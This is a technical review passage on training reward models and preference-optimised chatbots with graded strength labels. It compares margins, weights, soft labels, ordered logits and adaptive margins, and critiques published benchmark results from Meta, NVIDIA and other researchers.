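| Model trained | Ordinary DPO, best of three β values | SP²DPO, best setting | SP²DPO, all labelers and prompts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.45% | 7.55% | 6.82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.08% | 42.15% | 41.02% |
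| Mistral 7B | 32.57% | 31.23% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.80% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The best settings beat ordinary DPO on two of four models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because He and colleagues chose the settings by their scores on the same benchmark and had more settings to choose from than for ordinary DPO. The combined version, which avoids picking a labeler and prompt after seeing the results, scored slightly worse than ordinary DPO on all three models with a reported score.

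The magnitude and confidence scores also came from language models, so they don't show how strongly people preferred the responses or how sure they were. A developer could ask annotators "How much better is it?" and "How sure are you?", then show them some pairs again and send others to an expert. If the two answers measure different things, low confidence should predict which choices the expert overturns, even among pairs that annotators rated as equally far apart.

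## Do reward models improve when trained on strength labels?

Training on graded comparisons could help a reward model rank responses more accurately, estimate how strongly people prefer one response to another, or train a better chatbot. Researchers mostly report ranking accuracy, which is the easiest of these to measure. Ranking accuracy reveals little about preference strength, because doubling every reward difference leaves the rankings unchanged. It also may not predict how good the chatbot will be, because the chatbot learns from the size of its rewards as well as their order.

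### Five ways to use a grade

Ordinary training minimizes −log σ(d), where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The table lists five ways to add the annotator's grade to this loss, and how strongly each resulting loss pushes the two scores apart when d is 1.

| Method | Loss | Pull if "much better" | Pull if "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
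| Filtering | −log σ(d), strong grades only | 0.27 | None |
| Margin, m = 3 or 1 | −log σ(d − m) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Weight, w = 3 or 1 | −w log σ(d) | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Soft label, p = 0.95 or 0.75 | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Ordered logit, thresholds ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 | −log[σ(τ_high − d) − σ(τ_low − d)] | 0.88 | 0 |

A margin of 3 and a weight of 3 seem to have nearly the same effect here, but their effects diverge as training proceeds. When d reaches 3, the gradient still has a magnitude of 0.50 with the margin but only 0.14 with the weight. The margin also changes what d means. Suppose annotators pick A 75% of the time and always use the strongest grade. Plain and weighted training both settle at a d of 1.10, the log-odds of a 75% preference, while training with a margin of 3 settles at 3.70.

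Weighting a pair has the same effect as repeating it in the data, so a minority with a strong preference can outvote a majority with a mild one. If 30% of annotators find A much better and 70% find B slightly better, plain training sets d, A's reward minus B's, to −0.85. If "much better" has a weight of 3 and "slightly better" a weight of 1, the weighted vote is 0.9 to 0.7 in A's favor and d becomes 0.25.

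Soft labels limit the gap that training creates between two responses' scores. A label of 0.95 pushes this gap, d, up less strongly than a binary label does, and it stops at d = 2.94, where the predicted probability is 95%. If d goes higher, the loss pushes it back down. For a label of 0.75, the limit is d = 1.10.

The ordered logit combines both kinds of behavior. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(d − 3), which is a margin of 3. Every other grade has a target halfway between its two thresholds. The target for "slightly better" is 1, so the last entry in the table is 0. The ordered logit's practical advantage is that training can learn the thresholds, whereas a developer has to choose margins, weights and soft labels by hand.

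### Meta adds a margin, then drops it

Meta used a margin to train the reward models for Llama 2. It tested two versions on the helpfulness model: a small margin, from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better / unsure", and a large one, from 3 down to 0. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Annotator's grade | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
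| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All grades | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The large margin improved accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and by 0.4 points overall. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of its 14 batches, so each model's overall accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points or more. Comparing models on the same pairs is somewhat more precise, but the average gain is still close to zero. Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chatbot. If so, the average understates the benefit, but Meta did not report testing chatbots trained with and without the margin.

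The margin also split the scores into a high cluster and a low cluster, and the large margin moved them further apart. We would expect this from a loss that keeps pushing the scores of winners and losers apart even after the model ranks them correctly. Meta noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this kind of change in the reward distribution, and suggested more work on calibration.

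Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had diminished as the data grew, though Meta gave no figures. One plausible reason for the decline is that a larger dataset contains more similar pairs, so the reward model can learn from choice frequencies what it previously learned from the grades.

Meta still collected four grades for Llama 3, but trained both the reward model and the DPO model only on pairs labeled "significantly better" or "better". With only two grades left, a margin would have been less useful. This filter probably discarded many pairs, given how common weak preferences had been in the Llama 2 data.

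Meta published no comparison with and without the filter, and a similar filter had made the reward model worse in OpenAI's summarization project. Filtering also leaves nothing in the data to keep the scores of similar responses close together, a problem that tie-aware losses address.

### Three losses on the same pairs

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference offers a cleaner comparison because the prompts and responses came from the same dataset in every case. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on 6,766 pairs with three versions of the loss, one plain, one with a margin and one with a weight. They set the margin or weight to 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade. They also trained a regression model to predict the helpfulness rating that annotators gave each response on its own. The scores below are from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each pair a good response with a worse one.

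| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The margin made no difference to the overall score, and the weight raised it by 1.2 points. Sampling error alone gives each overall score a standard error of about 0.6, and each row seems to come from a single training run, so the weight's advantage is suggestive at best. Plain training scored highest on reasoning but was weak in hard chat and safety.

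A second set of runs supports the weight a little more. Wang and colleagues continued training the finished regression model on the comparisons. The weight raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7, the margin left it at 93.0, and the plain loss lowered it to 92.7. They then raised the weighted model's score to 94.1 by moving its parameters further in the direction that training had moved them, but they tried many step sizes and picked the best.

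They conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in it. The regression result fits this conclusion, since separate ratings did as well as graded comparisons. But the ratings couldn't simply replace the comparisons, because converting rating differences into preferences gave comparatively poor Bradley-Terry models in early experiments.

NVIDIA's filtering may have made the strength labels more useful here. Ordinary training learns that a preference is weak from disagreement among annotators, and NVIDIA had removed most of that disagreement. This left the strength labels as the main sign of how close a pair was, so they might add less to a dataset that keeps its split votes.

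### Treating grades as shares of a vote

Soft labels need a rule for turning "slightly better" into a probability. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose that a label should estimate the share of the population that would prefer response A. An individual annotator can be far off, as long as the labels average out to the true share. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition in which 787 people guessed an ox's weight and their average was off by one pound.

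Suppose 75% of people prefer A. If annotators always use the available labels nearest to the true share, their answers look like this:

| Available labels | What annotators answer | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 75% answer 1, 25% answer 0 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | Half answer 1, half answer 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Everyone answers 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Labels in all three formats have the same average, so with unlimited data they lead to the same reward model. Finer labels are less noisy, which helps when data are limited. We can turn a label of 0.75 into a binary one by tossing a coin that lands on A 75% of the time, but the toss only adds noise. Liu and colleagues use this relationship to prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter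 bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

The theorem gives the direction of the benefit but not its size. It offers another explanation for why Meta's gains faded as its dataset grew, although Meta used a margin rather than soft labels.

The argument depends on annotators' grades matching the population's choices. To encourage this, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Annotators who follow this instruction estimate how many people would agree instead of how much better the response is. Almost everyone prefers the paragraph that spells "receive" correctly, so the typo pair should get the strongest label, the same as the warfarin pair. If annotators ignore the instruction and call the typo pair "slightly better", its soft label is wrong, and collecting more labels won't correct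 it.

### What do finer labels add in practice?

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues relabeled a binary dataset with a strong reward model, using its score differences to set the "true" population shares. They drew binary, three-level and five-level labels from those shares, with values of 0.2 and 0.8 for the intermediate levels of the five-level scale. They then trained two small reward models five times on each format.

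| Labels | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, RewardBench | Llama 1B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2B, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Exact shares | 81.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 94.0% |

On RewardBench, adding a third level gave about two thirds of the possible gain for Llama and three quarters for Gemma. The Fisher information calculation for close pairs showed a similar pattern. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, the gains were half a point or less, about the same as the variation between runs.

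The RewardBench gains are probably larger than human grades would produce, because the simulated annotators made no systematic errors and all used the scale in the same way. The labels also came from the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench at the time, and finer labels carry more information about that model's scores. Some of the improvement therefore comes from copying a model that already scored well on the benchmark.

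Liu and colleagues also varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 pairs. Replacing a quarter of the binary labels with ties raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about one point for both models. RewardBench accuracy showed no consistent trend as the share of ties rose to 75%, even though only 8,192 pairs had a winner at that point. When every pair was a tie, both models did no better than chance, since giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

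Ties had a much clearer effect on overconfidence. Without them, Gemma's average loss against the true shares was 6.48, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair. With 25% ties, the loss fell to 0.60. The model ranked most pairs correctly in both cases, so almost none of the improvement showed up in ranking accuracy.

### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models with an ordered logit that learns the thresholds between labels. In the symmetric version, "A is much better" and "B is much better" have thresholds at equal distances from 0. The asymmetric version learns all six thresholds separately. A third method, the all-threshold loss, treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question and sums the six losses.

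They compared these with a margin, a weight and soft labels in 12 settings, covering every combination of two NVIDIA datasets, three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks. The averages below count each setting equally.

| Loss | Average accuracy | Settings in which it scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ordered logit | 71.1% | 7 |
| Weight | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
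| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Asymmetric ordered logit | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit is the best of the six, by 1.7 points on average. But the main results only compare ways of using grades and include no plain Bradley-Terry model, so a developer who has only binary labels can't tell from them whether grades would help, or by how much.

The results also look noisy. The two ordered logit models differ only in whether three extra thresholds can vary freely, which should make little difference with thousands of training pairs. Yet the symmetric version did better by 3.5 points on average. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that annotators use the scale symmetrically, but it could equally reflect unstable training, since each result comes from a single run.

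Their test with incorrect labels suggests the same. They moved a share of the labels up or down one level at random, retrained the symmetric model and measured its RewardBench score.

| Labels moved by one level | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 84.6% |

The best score came from moving every label by one level in a random direction. This suggests that the model ranked responses well because the labels still indicated roughly which response won, and that the exact grade contributed little. A one-level move can turn "slightly better" into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it never turns a win for A into a win for B. Afsharrad and colleagues instead see the result as robustness, because the learned thresholds can adjust for errors in how people use the scale. But the errors here were random in direction, so there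 was no consistent habit for the thresholds to adjust for.

Replacing labels with completely random ones did more harm. The RewardBench score fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them.

### Smaller errors or a smaller scale?

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with plain Bradley-Terry in one analysis of the pairs each model ranked wrongly on RewardBench. Both models started from Llama 3.1 8B and were trained on HelpSteer2.

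| | Plain Bradley-Terry | Symmetric ordered logit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked wrongly | 433 | 282 |
| Average lead of the wrong response | 3.827 | 0.501 |
| Largest lead of the wrong response | About 20 | About 2.5 |

A 35% drop in errors would be the strongest evidence so far that grades improve ranking. However, 282 errors in 2,985 tasks would mean an accuracy of 90.6%, but the same method scores 84.3% in the main results. That score averages four categories of different sizes, though this weighting doesn't appear to explain the whole gap. The error counts may come from a different checkpoint.

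The 87% fall in the size of errors may reflect only a change of scale, because reward scores have no natural unit. If we divided all the plain model's scores by 7.6, its average error would also be about 0.5, and it would rank every pair as before. The largest error shrank by a factor of about 8, nearly the same as the average, which is what a change of scale alone would produce.

The two models probably have different scales. Once an ordered logit has placed every training pair between the right thresholds, doubling all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent endless growth, and they show in an appendix that it also keeps the scores small. In a run on HelpSteer3 data, average scores on new pairs settled between 0 and 2 for chosen responses and between −1 and −2 for rejected ones.

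A plain Bradley-Terry model has no such anchor and can become very overconfident on a small dataset. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for up to eight passes through the data, whereas Meta used one because longer training could overfit.

The smaller scale still has some value, because under Bradley-Terry a wrong lead of 3.8 means the model assigned 98% probability to the wrong answer. But a developer could correct that overconfidence without collecting any grades, by dividing the scores by a constant fitted on held-out pairs. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the rewards relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and developers tune that penalty separately. A fairer comparison would first put both models on the same scale, for example by dividing each wrong lead by that model's typical lead on pairs it ranks correctly.

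### Do the scores recover preference strength?

Predicting the grades on new pairs is a more direct test of whether a reward model has learned preference strength. Afsharrad and colleagues did this with 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, whose grades run from −3 to 3. The ordered logit has its own thresholds for converting a reward difference into a grade. For the other models, the researchers froze the scores after training and then fitted thresholds. The last row is a simple benchmark based on the mix of grades in the whole dataset.

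| Method | Exact grade | Within one level | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Soft labels, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Weight, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Guessing 0 for every pair | 22% | 55% | 1.40 |

The ordered logit clearly beat the constant guess, so its reward differences contain information about strength. It did even better on the larger HelpSteer3 dataset, predicting about 55% of grades exactly and 85% within one level.

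The other three methods did worse than the constant guess, although even a model with no information about strength should match it if its thresholds are set well. The likely problem is that Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds on the models' training pairs. The margin model's average error was 0.99 levels on those pairs and 2.18 on new ones, so the thresholds suited reward differences that were much larger or more accurate than those on the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on separate data would have tested the older methods more fairly. The experiment shows that the ordered logit can recover some strength, but it leaves open whether the other methods can too.

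There is no comparison with a plain Bradley-Terry model here either. That comparison matters most for judging the value of strength labels, because a reward model may already learn something about strength from how often people choose one response over another.

### A distribution of ratings instead of a score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a different approach and replaces the single score with a distribution. The reward model reads a response and gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. If p_A(s) is the probability that A's rating is s, then

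P(A beats B) = Σ_s p_A(s) × P(B's rating is below s).

Suppose the model gives A a 60% chance of a rating of 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, and gives B even chances of a 7 and a 6. A's 8 beats either of B's ratings, and its 7 beats only the 6, so A wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Training raises the probability that the chosen response wins. A developer who needs a single score can use the average rating.

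The method is "ordinal" in its output and can train on binary labels. It raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across several benchmarks compared with a Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model. The gain came from the form of the model, not from richer labels.

In an optional extra step, someone labels each response good, normal or bad, and training concentrates that response's ratings in 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 accordingly. These labels add information that comparisons lack. Two invented court cases can both receive low ratings, whereas a reward difference shows only that they are similar. The researchers tested this on 31,000 role-playing examples, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of general preference data without quality labels. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair correctly.

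| Method | Role-play data only | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Rating distribution | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Rating distribution with quality labels | 72.1% | 75.8% |

The rating distribution with quality labels did best both times, but using a margin came within about a point of it. The gap widened on tests of whether the top-rated response was good or the bottom-rated one was bad. With mixed data, for example, its top-rated response was good 55.8% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the margin. A method trained on quality labels has an obvious advantage on such tests.

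On general benchmarks, the quality labels hardly changed the overall average, which fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points for three model sizes and rose by 0.7 for the largest. They raised scores more consistently on tasks with verifiable answers, by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The researchers attribute the uneven results to their labels, which came from an AI model with light human correction.

Quality labels improved calibration more. When the model sorted RewardBench responses into the three quality bands, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 5.2 percentage points, down from 10.6 without the labels. The labels define those same bands, so we would expect them to help most on this task.

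### Does a better ranking produce a better chatbot?

Wang and colleagues also used the grades to train chatbots. They trained Llama 3.1 70B with plain, margin and weighted versions of the DPO loss, then tested the resulting models on three benchmarks that score responses with a language model.

| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
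| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| DPO with a margin | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| DPO with a weight | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0% |

The differences between the three versions are much too small to support Wang and colleagues' claim that the weighted version is best because it uses preference strength. The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points, the Arena-Hard intervals extend nearly 3 points either way, and all three versions scored below the starting model on Arena-Hard. The weighted version led plain DPO by only 0.08 points on MT-Bench, which they had also used to choose which checkpoints to keep.

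Changing the training algorithm had a far larger effect than changing the loss. REINFORCE generates new responses during training and scores them with a reward model. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model, which was trained with the weighted loss. The success of REINFORCE shows that this reward model was useful, but not how much the grades contributed, because a reward model trained without them might have worked nearly as well.

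Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, measured ranking, strength and chatbot quality in the same experiment. As in Suppes and Winet's design, a judge decides which of two pairs of responses has the larger gap. The loss for the stronger pair is then

−log σ(d_strong − m), where m is the current d of the weaker pair.

The margin therefore adapts during training, and nobody has to choose its value. If the weaker pair has a d of 1.5, the stronger pair needs a d above 1.5 before its pull drops below one half.

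Training could shrink the margin m just by making the weaker pair's d negative. To prevent this, Chittepu and colleagues treat m as a constant when they update the model. They also calculate m with a slowly changing copy of the model and keep it between 0 and 10, because unrestricted margins made training unstable.

They chose which pairs to compare in two ways. Balanced sampling makes every preference the stronger one equally often. With random sampling, a strong preference is the stronger one more often, so it appears more often in the loss, much as if it had a larger weight. In most experiments the labels came from UltraFeedback's scores. The chatbot was Llama 3.2 3B, and the results are averages over six runs.

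| DPO version | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Rank correlation with score gaps | Wins against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2% | 0.30 | | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.30 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 71.9% | 0.35 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Weight equal to the score gap | 72.1% | 0.35 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Adaptive margin, balanced sampling | 80.0% | 0.37 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
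| Adaptive margin, random sampling | 71.1% | 0.37 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Balanced sampling improved ranking accuracy by almost 9 points, but it produced a worse chatbot than random sampling, even though random sampling ranked pairs no better than plain DPO. The extra accuracy came mostly from weak preferences, while accuracy on strong ones fell. Chittepu and colleagues think the model overfitted to noise in the weak preferences. That is plausible, because UltraFeedback's winners are arbitrary when responses have equal scores.

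The rank correlation, which measures whether larger reward differences go with larger score gaps, is a slightly better guide to chatbot quality here. Every version that used strength information had a higher correlation than plain DPO and won more than half of its comparisons against it. But the correlation doesn't separate good methods from mediocre ones. A margin and a weight based on the same score gaps had equal correlations, even though the margin produced a clearly better chatbot. In NVIDIA's reward model experiment, the weight beat the margin instead.

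UltraRM, a reward model from the same project as UltraFeedback, determined the wins against plain DPO, so its scores may reflect the same preferences that the chatbots learned. On AlpacaEval, a more independent check, random sampling beat plain DPO by 2.5 points, while the other strength-based versions were within a point of plain DPO.

Chittepu and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 5,000 preferences, in which GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two preferences was stronger about 10,000 times. The adaptive-margin chatbot again ranked pairs no better than plain DPO, at 63% for both, but it won 65% of direct comparisons with it and scored 12.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with DPO's 8.9%. The margin taken from UltraFeedback's scores did nearly as well on AlpacaEval, at 11.8%. Each method was run only once, and the adaptive version used the roughly 10,000 strength judgments in addition to the preferences.
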